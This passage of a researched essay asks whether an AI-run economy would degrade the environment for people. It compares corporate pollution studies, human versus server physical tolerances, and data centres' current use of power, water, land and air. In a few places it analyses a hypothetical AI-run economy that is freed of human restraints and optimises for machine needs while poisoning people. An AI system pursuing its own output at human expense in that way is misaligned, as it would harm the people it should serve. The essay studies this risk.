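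The model has other limits. Its people never change their behaviour when food runs short: the elites don't cut their rations, the commoners don't revolt, and nobody trades with another society or passes a law. The researchers chose its numbers to illustrate different outcomes, not to match any real society's history. The delay follows directly from the assumption that elites draw a bigger ration from a common store, so the model isn't evidence that such delays happened. It does show that elites who are fully exposed in the long run can be unaffected while their decisions still matter.

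### Pollution by companies

Pollution can harm a company's owners, managers and workers, but the company itself has no body to protect. Its decisions follow accounts and legal duties that leave out bodily harm unless a law, a lawsuit or a customer puts a price on it. If decision-makers' own exposure to pollution does little to restrain companies, the strength of legal and customer pressure should explain much of how they pollute.

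Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened when one of the pressures weakened. Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they have invested in it, and it usually protects a parent company that owns a smaller one, called a subsidiary. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million a site. Some federal appeals courts had held parent companies responsible for an insolvent subsidiary's site merely because they could control the subsidiary. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that parents were liable as operators only if they had directly run the polluting facility.

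The ruling changed the law in some parts of the country but hardly at all in others, where courts already used a narrow test. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas before and after it. They controlled for differences between parent companies and between chemicals, so in effect they compared plants with the same owner or the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment didn't detectably change, so the extra waste came from spending less on prevention rather than from making more goods.

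The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that would have struggled to pay for a clean-up. The ruling did not change where anyone lived, and managers and neighbours still breathed the same air, so bodily exposure can't explain the difference. The increase was modest, at 5–9%. Permits and inspections remained in force and the subsidiaries themselves could still be sued, so the estimate shows the effect of loosening one restraint among several.

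The evidence is less clear on whether companies pollute more where their executives never go. In *Do facilities with distant headquarters pollute more?* (2004), the sociologist Don Grant and his colleagues compared US chemical plants using the emissions reported for 2000. Plants with distant headquarters emitted more on average, but not once the researchers allowed for the amount of chemicals on site and other factors. Among the plants run from afar, those in communities with more associations, churches and informal meeting places emitted significantly less. Residents who know one another can presumably organise against a polluter, though these communities may differ in other ways too.

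Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that, among plants that had to start disclosing more of their toxic emissions, those near headquarters improved more than those farther away. Lee found no effect of geography itself, but found that plants lower in the corporate hierarchy generated more chemical hazards. Lee and Pratima Bansal found a similar pattern among the 67 largest American chemical groups, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. Only 6% of the groups' 7,400 business locations did pollution-intensive work, and the worst polluters were overwhelmingly several layers of ownership below the parent. These layers could shield the parent from liability, as in the Bestfoods case, or merely reflect how the groups grew by buying other firms.

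Executives' personal attachments can affect their business decisions. *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies* compared plants owned by the same large US companies between 1992 and 2019. Plants in the chief executive's home state, or within 100 miles of the executive's home county, released about 20% less toxic pollution per unit of production than the company's other plants. When a new chief executive arrived from a different state, pollution intensity fell at plants in the newcomer's home state and rose at those in the predecessor's. These shifts make it hard to attribute the difference to local laws or the type of plant.

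This kind of care was weaker in companies with stronger oversight of their managers. It also shrank after a 2003 US dividend tax cut gave executives who owned many shares more reason to pay out profits. The researchers treat cleaner hometown plants as a cost to shareholders, since managers are spending the company's money on a personal preference, though they accept that people living nearby may benefit. Managers' attachment to their hometowns protected some places, but it had the most effect where they were under the least pressure to maximize profit. Critch's worry about competition is similar, because a company that spends nothing on such preferences has lower costs.

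Companies can also pollute on a large scale while all the usual restraints are formally in place. For six decades, DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) asked why litigation, regulation and concern for reputation failed to stop it. Using internal company documents that had come out in trials, they ruled out ignorance and bad management. They argue that polluting was a rational choice for the shareholders, given reasonable estimates of the chance of getting caught, even if preventing it would have cost less than the damage to people's health. According to Chicago Booth, DuPont increased production and stopped only in 2013, as lawsuits mounted. The damage cost the company around $1 billion.

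An earlier version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* puts much of the blame on the delay between releasing the chemical and paying for it. For example, to a company that expects a 10% yearly return on its money, a $1 billion penalty thirty years away is equivalent to paying about $57 million today, and half that if it sees an even chance of never paying. The same would be true for any decision-maker that discounts the future at that rate, with or without a body. The other common cause Shapira and Zingales identified was that DuPont controlled most of the information about its own emissions, so regulators, courts and customers learned too little and too late.

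DuPont is a single case, and Shapira and Zingales chose it because deterrence had failed. It can't show how often companies make the same calculation and decide to clean up.

### How closely companies resemble an AI-run economy

Companies are the closest historical example of decision-makers without bodies. They react to prices and penalties, can outlive any manager, and can push their losses onto others through insolvency. An AI-run economy would probably share these traits, and outsiders might find it even harder to learn what it was doing. Regulators who couldn't keep up with DuPont's chemists would have more trouble with firms whose decisions no person had made or read, unless the regulators had their own AI tools that they could trust.

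But every company involves people at every level. Shareholders want money for human purposes, staff can refuse orders or leak documents, and human courts held the trials that exposed DuPont's records. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that companies cut their toxic releases after activist investors pressed them on the environment. The companies did this by spending more on new equipment and processes, and the air improved within a mile of the plants. Such campaigns work because managers answer to shareholders, some of whom care about clean air.

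The studies of companies therefore measure what happens when one restraint weakens while most others hold. In the Bestfoods case, toxic waste rose by a few per cent. There is no sound way to extrapolate from that to an economy with no restraints, because no company has ever operated in one. The studies do make it harder to believe that executives' own physical needs are enough to keep pollution down. DuPont polluted for sixty years even though its executives needed clean water as much as anyone.

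## What physical conditions do people need, and what do machines need?

A data centre beside one of DuPont's plants could cool its servers with the local water even if that water were unfit to drink. The argument's third step, that machines need different physical conditions from people, is one of the easier ones to test because the limits of both bodies and servers are well documented.

### How much heat people can survive

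A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat, according to *Global Heat Wave Hazard Considering Humidity Effects during the 21st Century*, and has to lose all of it to keep a steady body temperature. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, gives the balance as *S = M ± R ± C ± K − E*. *S* is the heat that builds up in the body and *M* is the heat it produces. *R*, *C* and *K* are the heat gained or lost through radiation, moving air and direct contact, and *E* is the heat lost as sweat evaporates. When the surroundings are hotter than the skin, they add heat, and only evaporating sweat can remove it.

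Sweat evaporates slowly in humid air, so climate scientists often use the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool the air. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed that six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C would kill anyone. Their limit remains one of the most cited, according to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*. At that point sweat can't cool the skin below about 35 °C, so the body, with a core at 37 °C, can lose almost no heat. If all 100 watts of body heat stayed inside, a 70-kilogram person would warm by about 1.5 °C an hour and reach 43 °C in roughly four hours. A core temperature above 43 °C is fatal in 99.9% of cases, according to *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues, 2023).

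Sherwood and Huber's limit applies to an idealised person who is unclothed, completely at rest, in the shade and fully used to the heat. Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, tested the limit on volunteers at Penn State University. The volunteers did light activity in a chamber that the researchers gradually made hotter or more humid until each person's core temperature began to climb without levelling off. This rise began at wet-bulb temperatures of 30–31 °C in warm, humid air and 25–28 °C in hot, dry air, according to Penn State.

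The two limits are consistent because they measure different things. At 35 °C, even a resting body that sweats perfectly can't shed its heat. At about 31 °C, a lightly active body starts to lose control of its temperature. This is dangerous but not immediately fatal, and the person can recover by resting or moving somewhere cooler.

Vanos and colleagues modelled the conditions that would raise a person's core temperature to 43 °C within six hours. In the shade at 50% humidity, they put the limit for a healthy young adult at an air temperature of 43.3 °C. At 90% humidity the limit falls to 35.6 °C. Dry heat is especially dangerous for people over 65, who sweat less. Their limit at 10% humidity is 46.4 °C, whereas under the 35 °C wet-bulb rule it would be above 60 °C. *How hot is too hot for people?* uses the same model and finds that a young adult at 50% humidity can safely keep doing light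 housework only up to about 36.5 °C.

Heatwaves have already gone beyond some of these limits. Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026) describes a study by the climate scientist Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick and her colleagues of six heatwaves between 2003 and 2024, none of which came near a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. All six included periods that people over 65 could not have survived in full sun, and in Phoenix, Arizona, and Larkana, Pakistan, some periods would have killed them even in the shade. The Phoenix heatwave of July 2023 had 31 days in a row at 110 °F (43 °C) or more. *Phoenix's July 2023 heat wave never came close to the 35°C wet-bulb* (Brown, 2026) reports that 24% of its six-hour periods were deadly for older people in direct sun, mostly when humidity was 20% or less. These findings are model estimates for people who stay put for six hours, not counts of deaths.

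### How much heat servers can take

The usual reference for computers is a set of guidelines from ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers. The guidelines give a recommended range of conditions for reliable and efficient running, and a wider allowable range in which manufacturers check that the equipment still works. Two ASHRAE subcommittee leaders stress in DCD, a data-centre trade publication, that the guidelines are voluntary. An operator can run servers hotter to save on cooling, but risks more failures and warranty problems.

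ASHRAE has recommended air at 18–27 °C for computing equipment since 2008, when it widened an earlier range of 20–25 °C, according to the ASHRAE Journal (2022). The allowable maximum is 32 °C for class A1 equipment and 35 °C for A2, according to Electronics Cooling. It is 40 °C for A3 and 45 °C for A4, according to D-Central's *ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines*, a hardware vendor's glossary. Powerful air-cooled chips need colder rooms. For the high-density class, H1, ASHRAE recommends no more than 22 °C and allows no more than 25 °C, according to Upsite's *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines*.

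Liquid cooling removes much of this difficulty. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the company's 2026 Rubin servers, which pump a mixture of water and glycol through metal plates on the chips. The liquid can enter at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, and NVIDIA says the processors still run at full performance. The room can be as warm as a summer day. Outside, fans blow air over large radiators called dry coolers, which cool the liquid back to 45 °C without evaporating any water.

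Dry coolers work about as well in humid air as in dry air, while the highest temperature a person can safely tolerate falls steeply as humidity rises. But dry coolers still need outdoor air that is cooler than the liquid, so in very hot weather the operator has to switch on chillers, which are large refrigerators, and pay for the electricity. NVIDIA, which is describing its own new product, expects chillers to run on only a few days a year even in warmer climates, though it concedes that cooling a data centre in Phoenix is very different from cooling one in the Scottish Highlands.

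### Oxygen and the servers in nitrogen

Air at sea level contains about 21% oxygen. US workplace regulators treat air with less than 19.5% as deficient and air with more than 23.5% as a fire hazard. People can adapt to less oxygen, as the inhabitants of high Andean towns have, but a person breathing pure nitrogen passes out within seconds and dies within minutes.

Computers don't need oxygen, and both oxygen and moisture slowly corrode them. In 2018 Microsoft filled a steel tube the size of a shipping container with 864 servers and dry nitrogen, sank it 117 feet (36 metres) deep off Scotland's Orkney Islands, and raised it two years later. Microsoft's summary, *Project Natick*, gives the servers' failure rate as one-eighth that of a control group on land.

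TechSpot reports that Microsoft lost 6 of 855 servers under water and 8 of 135 on land. Those failure rates, 0.7% and 5.9%, fit the one-eighth figure. TechRadar reports 8 failures out of 855, which would make the rate under water about one-sixth of the rate on land. Both give a total slightly below the 864 servers Microsoft says it installed. Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap between the failure rates, but with only 14 failures in TechSpot's version, the true rate on land could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to more than 20 times the rate under water.

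The cause of the difference is less certain. Microsoft's researchers suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of technicians, who can bump equipment, were responsible. The steady temperature of the sea may also have helped. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* objected that the two groups had different set-ups, so the comparison couldn't show whether being under water mattered. To test these explanations separately, Microsoft would have needed, for example, a sealed nitrogen room on land and a sealed room of ordinary air, with technicians kept out of both. Microsoft has since ended the project.

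Even so, Natick showed that servers can run for two years in an atmosphere that would kill a person, and may last longer there. But AI infrastructure as a whole depends on oxygen. Gas turbines and diesel generators burn fuel in it, and the technicians who keep factories and power lines running breathe it. Solar, wind and nuclear plants could supply power without combustion, and capable robots could do the technicians' work.

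### Radiation and Google's chip test

Google's Project Suncatcher is studying whether satellites could carry AI chips. To find out how much radiation the chips can withstand, its researchers placed a working server in a beam of high-energy protons (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*). They measured the dose in rad, a unit of energy absorbed per gram of material.

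Memory was the most sensitive part. Memory stress tests began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad. All the other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the researchers tried on a single chip. They estimate that a well-shielded chip in their chosen orbit would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

A dose of around 400 rad to the whole body within a few hours kills about half the people who receive it, if they get no medical care. The memory withstood about five times that dose before it began to malfunction. The margin is slightly larger than this suggests, because the researchers measured energy absorbed in silicon, and the same beam would deposit roughly a quarter more energy per gram in human tissue.

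The speed of the dose matters too, because a body can repair some of the damage from a slow dose, though the risk of cancer still rises. At the beam intensities the researchers used, 2,000 rad could take between two minutes and about 17 hours, but in orbit it would take 13 years. The fivefold margin therefore applies to a short, intense exposure, not to years in orbit. Even so, a person behind the same shielding would pass NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, in less than five months.

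Radiation also causes temporary errors in chips at doses far too low to damage them permanently. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues observed about one silent error, a wrong result with no warning, for every 17 rad, which would mean about nine a year per chip in orbit. They consider this probably acceptable for answering users' requests but want more research on its effect on training, which can run for weeks. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) still describes ordinary commercial chips' reliability under radiation as uncertain. Manufacturers can make chips more resistant, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out such chips for affordable AI computing because they cost more, perform worse and are several generations behind.

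Natural radiation at ground level is far too weak to threaten people or chips. Machines' greater tolerance for radiation would matter on Earth only after something like a large nuclear accident, when they could keep working in places that people had to leave.

### Dust, corrosive gases and poisons

Humidity and air pollution can together damage servers, so ASHRAE ties its recommended humidity limit to a corrosion test. An operator hangs strips of silver and copper in the server room and measures how thick a layer of corrosion forms in a month. The fifth edition of *Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments* recommends a relative humidity of up to 70% if the layer is less than 200 ångströms thick on the silver and 300 on the copper (300 ångströms is 30 billionths of a metre). Otherwise the limit is 50%. ASHRAE also advises operators to filter out dust, which can block airflow and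 cause short circuits when it absorbs moisture.

Some of the gases that corrode metal, such as sulphur dioxide and ozone, also harm people's lungs. Other pollutants harm only people. Carbon monoxide can kill people at concentrations that do not damage a server. DuPont's PFOA poses a risk to people who drink contaminated water for years, but not to a server cooled with that water. An AI system that looked after only its hardware would have a reason to filter sulphur dioxide from its air intake, but no reason to remove PFOA from a river.

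### Energy, water, food and parts

People and computers both turn almost all the energy they use into heat, but at very different rates. Humanitarian agencies plan for about 2,100 kilocalories of food per person per day. That is roughly 100 watts, about the heat a resting body gives off. A 2026 rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips needs 227,000 watts of cooling, according to Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. One rack gives off as much heat as about 2,300 resting people.

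A person needs two or three litres of drinking water a day, and humanitarian agencies aim for at least 15 litres to cover cooking and washing as well. Growing one person's food typically takes another 2,000–5,000 litres a day, much of it rain that falls on the fields. Data centres need very little water if the operator pays for dry cooling. NVIDIA says conventional cooling towers, which evaporate water, consume about 2.6 million US gallons a year for each megawatt. For a single 227-kilowatt rack, that is around 6,000 litres a day. NVIDIA claims that dry coolers in a favourable climate use almost no water.

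Machines need electricity and a supply of replacement parts instead of food. Microsoft's plan for sealed underwater data centres was to leave failed servers switched off and replace the whole set about every five years. On land, technicians replace failed chips by hand. A server can sit unpowered for months and then start again, while a person dies within minutes without oxygen and within days without water.

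| Condition | People | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and humidity | Lightly active young adults lose heat balance at a wet-bulb temperature of 30–31 °C in humid air (Vecellio and colleagues); the theoretical limit at rest is 35 °C | Air at 18–27 °C recommended, up to 32–45 °C allowed depending on class; liquid coolant at up to 45 °C (NVIDIA) |
| Oxygen | About 19.5–23.5% of the air at sea level | None for computing; gas and diesel generators need it |
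| Water | 2–3 litres a day to drink, at least 15 with cooking and washing, and thousands to grow food | Nearly none with dry cooling in favourable climates; about 27,000 litres a day per megawatt with cooling towers (NVIDIA) |
| Energy | About 100 watts, as food | About 227,000 watts per rack, as electricity (Supermicro) |
| Radiation | About 400 rad in a short time kills half of those exposed, without treatment | Memory irregular from 2,000 rad, measured in silicon (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) |
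| Pollutants | Harm from fine particles, carbon monoxide, PFOA and many other substances | Harm from dust and corrosive gases; many poisons have no effect |
| Food or spare parts | Food every day | New servers about every five years |

### Needs that people and machines share

The factories that make the chips, which the table leaves out, have stricter needs than data centres. Chips have features far smaller than a speck of dust, so filters clean the air continuously and workers wear full-body suits to keep their skin and hair off the chips. Between production steps, machines rinse the silicon with ultrapure water, which has had almost every mineral, microbe and particle removed. A large plant can use about 38,000 cubic metres of it a day, enough to meet the daily emergency minimum for about 2.5 million people, although factories can recycle much of it.

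Ultrapure water doesn't have to be made from drinking water. Singapore supplies its chip factories with treated sewage, and a coastal plant could use seawater if it paid for the energy to remove the salt. Chipmakers prefer clean rivers and aquifers because they are still the cheapest source. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, chipmakers brought in water by lorry, while the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland.

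Both also need reliable electricity. A city without power soon loses its water pumps, its refrigerated food and much of its hospital care. In a chip factory, even a brief power cut can ruin silicon that has spent weeks in production. When a winter storm cut electricity in Texas in February 2021, Samsung needed more than a month to return its Austin plant to normal. Data centres can be more flexible. The Natick servers ran well on the Orkney grid, which uses wind, solar and experimental sources. Microsoft's team said most operators of data centres on land would consider that grid unreliable.

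People and machines are also vulnerable to extreme weather. When London passed 40 °C for the first time, in July 2022, cooling failed at Google and Oracle data centres, and both companies had to shut down equipment. In 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded the town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and halted mines that supply much of the very pure quartz used to make silicon for chips. An AI-run economy aimed only at its own output would still benefit somewhat from a cool planet with few violent storms. It would benefit less than people do, because the main effect of an extra degree of heat on a data centre is a higher electricity bill.

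### Why it is cheaper to seal off machines

A sealed server room needs a shell, a power line, a data cable and a way to remove heat. It can be small because the servers don't move or need daylight, and the cooling loop can run for years on the same liquid. In Project Natick, Microsoft fitted all this into one steel tube and left it unattended for two years.

Sealing people off completely is far harder. In 1991 eight volunteers moved into Biosphere 2, a set of airtight greenhouses in Arizona that covered about 1.3 hectares and cost roughly $150 million, or nearly $19 million per person. They were supposed to grow their own food and recycle their air and water for two years. Within 16 months the oxygen had fallen from 21% to about 14%, partly because microbes in the rich soil were consuming it, and the managers had to pump more in. Harvests were poor and the volunteers lost weight. Later designers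 might do better, but growing food took up most of the space and caused most of the trouble, and machines don't need food.

Partial protection costs much less. Air conditioning and filters can keep a home safe through a heatwave or a month of smog, as the purifiers did for China's leaders, but they don't protect the farms that feed its occupants. The world uses about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, and covering all of it with glasshouses would be enormously expensive. Stored or indoor-grown food could sustain a few thousand wealthy people or essential technicians for a long time, but not eight billion people.

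Operators of machines can also accept losses that a population can't. Ben Cutler, who led Project Natick, had an economic model of how many servers he could lose in a given time and still match a data centre on land. His team could write off a broken server and leave it in place. No decent government would plan a shelter that way, so shelters need spare air supplies, doctors and a way out.

Sealing machines off from their surroundings helps chips in racks most. Power lines, mines and robots that work outdoors remain exposed to floods, grit and heat, and batteries age faster in high temperatures. Owners can protect some of this equipment, but full protection from the weather would be too expensive.

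### Which differences create a conflict?

People and machines differ most clearly in their tolerance of oxygen, but this difference alone creates no conflict. Microsoft sealed its servers in a tube of nitrogen, and whatever benefit that gave them, changing the air outside would have added nothing. Differences in radiation tolerance create no conflict either, because chips work well without radiation. Machines don't need food, but this conflicts with farming only if data centers and farms need the same land.

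People and machines both need fresh water, electricity and sites with cheap cooling, and one user's share can reduce what is left for others. How much AI infrastructure already takes has to be measured locally. The conflict also depends on choices. Dry coolers save water but use more electricity in hot weather. An AI-run economy with cheap electricity could desalinate its own water and leave the rivers alone, or it could take river water because that was even cheaper.

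Differences between what people and machines can tolerate become dangerous when industry changes the environment as a by-product. If a factory releases a poison that doesn't harm its machines, whoever controls the factory saves the cost of preventing the release. Heat could work in a similar way. If burning gas is the cheapest way to power a data centre, the resulting warming will raise its cooling bill slightly but may kill an older person in Larkana during the summer.

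## Is AI infrastructure already taking power, water, land and clean air from people?

Data centres use the same grids, rivers and farmland as homes and farms. They did so before the AI boom, because they also run email, banking and video streaming. Many available figures cover all data centres, so they overstate what AI uses.

### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7% of world use, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at about 28,600 TWh. In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, and in 2026 it raised this to 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand. By November 2026 its projection was 1,000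 TWh, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

AI is the fastest-growing part of data centres' electricity use. Data centres built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while data centres as a whole used 17% more. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but making a video or running an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

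Other users are still adding far more to electricity demand than data centres are. The IEA expects world electricity use to grow by 3.6%, or about 1,000 TWh, in 2026. That is roughly twice what it expects data centres to add in five years. Factories, air conditioners and electric cars are among the main causes. At a global level, data centres are not yet taking electricity away from people.

The strain is local. China, the US and the European Union hold 80% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the grids could supply at their busiest hour, though the IEA expects some of those projects never to go ahead. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection. *The IEA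 Weighs in* counts 70 gigawatts (GW) of such proposals, of which 5.6 GW are under construction. The IEA thinks 15–27 GW might be running by 2030.

### Household bills

A large new electricity customer can raise or lower other people's bills. Much of a bill pays for power lines and plants that cost about the same however much electricity people use, so a data centre can take on part of that cost and lower everyone's rate. The IEA compares this to an airline that can cut its average fare on a route where its planes are reliably full. But if a grid has no spare capacity, the utility has to build more, and households may pay for some of it.

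States where electricity sales grew have tended to see lower prices, but that could be because companies build data centres where electricity is already cheap. Researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund, and the software company Watershed tried to rule this out in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026). They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects where data centres go but doesn't otherwise affect prices. They concluded that growth in demand did lower prices. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, reports that doubling a state's data-centre capacity cut residential rates by about 3.5% between 2015 and 2024. That would save about $5 on a $150 bill.

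Those data stop in 2024, and the next year was different in some places. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern US, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, attributes part of the jump to growing demand, mainly from data centres. It also lists many unrelated causes of rising rates elsewhere.

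Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied prices from 2020 to 2025, which includes the start of that jump. They estimated that new data centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to residential prices and $5.40 to industrial ones, about 4% of the residential increase over those years and 15% of the industrial one (reported in Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $1.50 more. A team at Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) compared ZIP codes with and without data centres and could not distinguish the effect on bills from zero. Its estimates included an increase of 35 cents a month and a decrease of $2.

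The effects are clearer in wholesale prices, which utilities pay to generators. When power lines into an area are full, the local price includes a congestion charge. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found that an area's first data centre raised this charge by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the following year, according to *Don’t Blame the Data Centers*. A team at Cornell University found much larger increases in overall wholesale prices on crowded grids in 2025, almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth, but no significant change in New York, which has fewer data centres. Wholesale power is only part of a household bill, so bills rise by much less.

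The Cornell team also calculated who paid for grid construction, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). Spending on four large grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025. Data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of the 2025 total but paid about $3 billion, while households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion and paid more than $16 billion. The rules often divide costs by past consumption, which leaves out data centres that haven't been built yet.

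These figures support a narrower claim than the headlines about them. Data centres left $5.1 billion of their costs for others to pay, and households paid at least $12.5 billion more than their share. Even if households had covered all of the data centres' unpaid costs, that would explain only about 40% of their overpayment. The rest must have come from costs left unpaid by other users, such as factories and offices.

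So far, data centres have probably either saved the average American household a few dollars a month on electricity or added a dollar or two to its monthly bill. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA similarly found no consistent link between data-centre capacity and higher prices. But Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI construction will raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

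A small average effect can still matter a great deal to poor people. Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that the share of households spending more than 6% of their income on energy rose 76% more in rural areas than in cities. An older person who can't afford to run an air conditioner during a heatwave may face conditions that physiologists have found to be deadly. None of these studies measured whether this had happened.

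### Water

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons (66 billion litres) of water on site in 2023. US farmers take that much from rivers and wells for irrigation every three and a half hours. Generating the data centres' electricity used a further 211 billion gallons, equal to just under two days of irrigation withdrawals. That figure includes evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, much of which would happen without data centres.

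Data centres use a much larger share of the water in some towns. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water the city supplied. Residents learned this only after a court case that the city brought to keep the figure from a newspaper.

Data centres can make local water shortages worse because their cooling towers evaporate the most water on hot days, when farmers and households also need the most. In Virginia, which has had a severe drought, regulators are studying whether to designate "water scarcity areas" in the east of the state. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation now supports a data centre moratorium, which it did not in the previous legislative session (Heckt, *In Hanover County, environmental groups rally for statewide data center moratorium*). The group is worried about future supply and has not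 shown that data centres have already caused a shortage.

A city commission in Fort Worth, Texas, has recommended requiring data centres to use closed-loop cooling systems that don't evaporate water. In most places where data centres compete with people for water, companies could therefore avoid the conflict by paying more for cooling.

### Land

Data centres themselves take up little land. Meta is building a campus on 2,250 acres (about 900 hectares) of former farmland in Richland Parish, Louisiana, for at least 2 GW of computing, or roughly an acre per megawatt. The IEA expects worldwide data-centre capacity to double from 120 GW to about 240 GW by 2030. At Meta's acreage per megawatt, all those data centres would cover about 240,000 acres, which is about 0.03% of American farmland. The American Farmland Trust, a conservation group, estimated that the US lost or degraded around 2,000 acres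 of farmland a day between 2001 and 2016, mostly to housing and other development, so 240,000 acres is about four months of that loss.

Power plants can need much more land. Supplying 1,000 TWh a year from solar panels would take about a million hectares, assuming six acres for each megawatt of panels and an average output of a quarter of their maximum. That is less than 0.1% of the world's cropland. But solar developers can often pay more for a field than a farmer can earn from it, so they might still build on good farmland while poorer land stands empty.

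The nuisance to a data centre's neighbours often comes from the power lines that supply it. In Virginia, State Senator Russet Perry complains that "massive transmission lines threaten our homes, schools, churches, and farms". A power line takes only a narrow strip of land out of cultivation, but a utility can usually force a landowner to accept the line.

### Air pollution and the Memphis turbines

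xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre in south Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before it had enough power from the grid, and brought in gas turbines on trailers. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, published aerial images showing 35 turbines, most of them running. None had an air permit. The company relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, and the law centre argued that the exemption didn't cover turbines of that size. In July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

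Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone. xAI's data centre is a few miles from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood surrounded by heavy industry, in a county that already had poor air. How much pollution the turbines added is disputed. The city tested the air for two days in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but it didn't measure ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide close to the site had risen by 79% since the data centre opened. Satellites measure the gas through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so this doesn't show exactly what people breathed at ground level. Neither result shows whether anybody became ill because of xAI, since Boxtown's residents had breathed pollution from other plants for decades.

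Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues estimated how much pollution American data centres would cause through power plants, backup diesel generators and chip factories. They then used an Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate where it would spread and how many people it would harm. They concluded that it could cause around 1,300 early deaths and cost the public more than $20 billion each year by about 2030. Estimates of all US deaths from fine-particle pollution vary widely, but many are between 50,000 and 100,000 a year, so data centres would account for roughly 1–3% of them.

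Their result depends heavily on its assumptions. Most of the dollar cost comes from valuing each early death at more than $10 million. The forecast assumes that electricity demand will grow quickly and that fossil-fuel plants will supply much of the increase. The government model is simplified for quick comparisons, and the figures for diesel generators rely on guesses about how often they run. The estimate also largely leaves out the renewable power that technology companies buy to match their use. Ren's side can reasonably answer that a solar farm in another state doesn't clean the air beside a gas plant.

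The assumption about fossil fuels looks reasonable. The IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity used by American data centres in 2030, and coal to supply about half of the electricity for China's AI data centres. By August 2026 developers had planned about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly the capacity of all the gas plants in the European Union. The IEA expects emissions linked to data centres to rise by 70% by 2030. It separately forecasts emissions of about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the world's power sector.

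### Moratoria

Local opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. By August, at least one city or county in most US states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). That month Texas paused grid approvals, which gave it a way to slow data centres without banning their construction. The city council in Denton, Texas, later approved a 90-day pause on data centres. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* cites an exit poll from November's midterm elections in which large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community.

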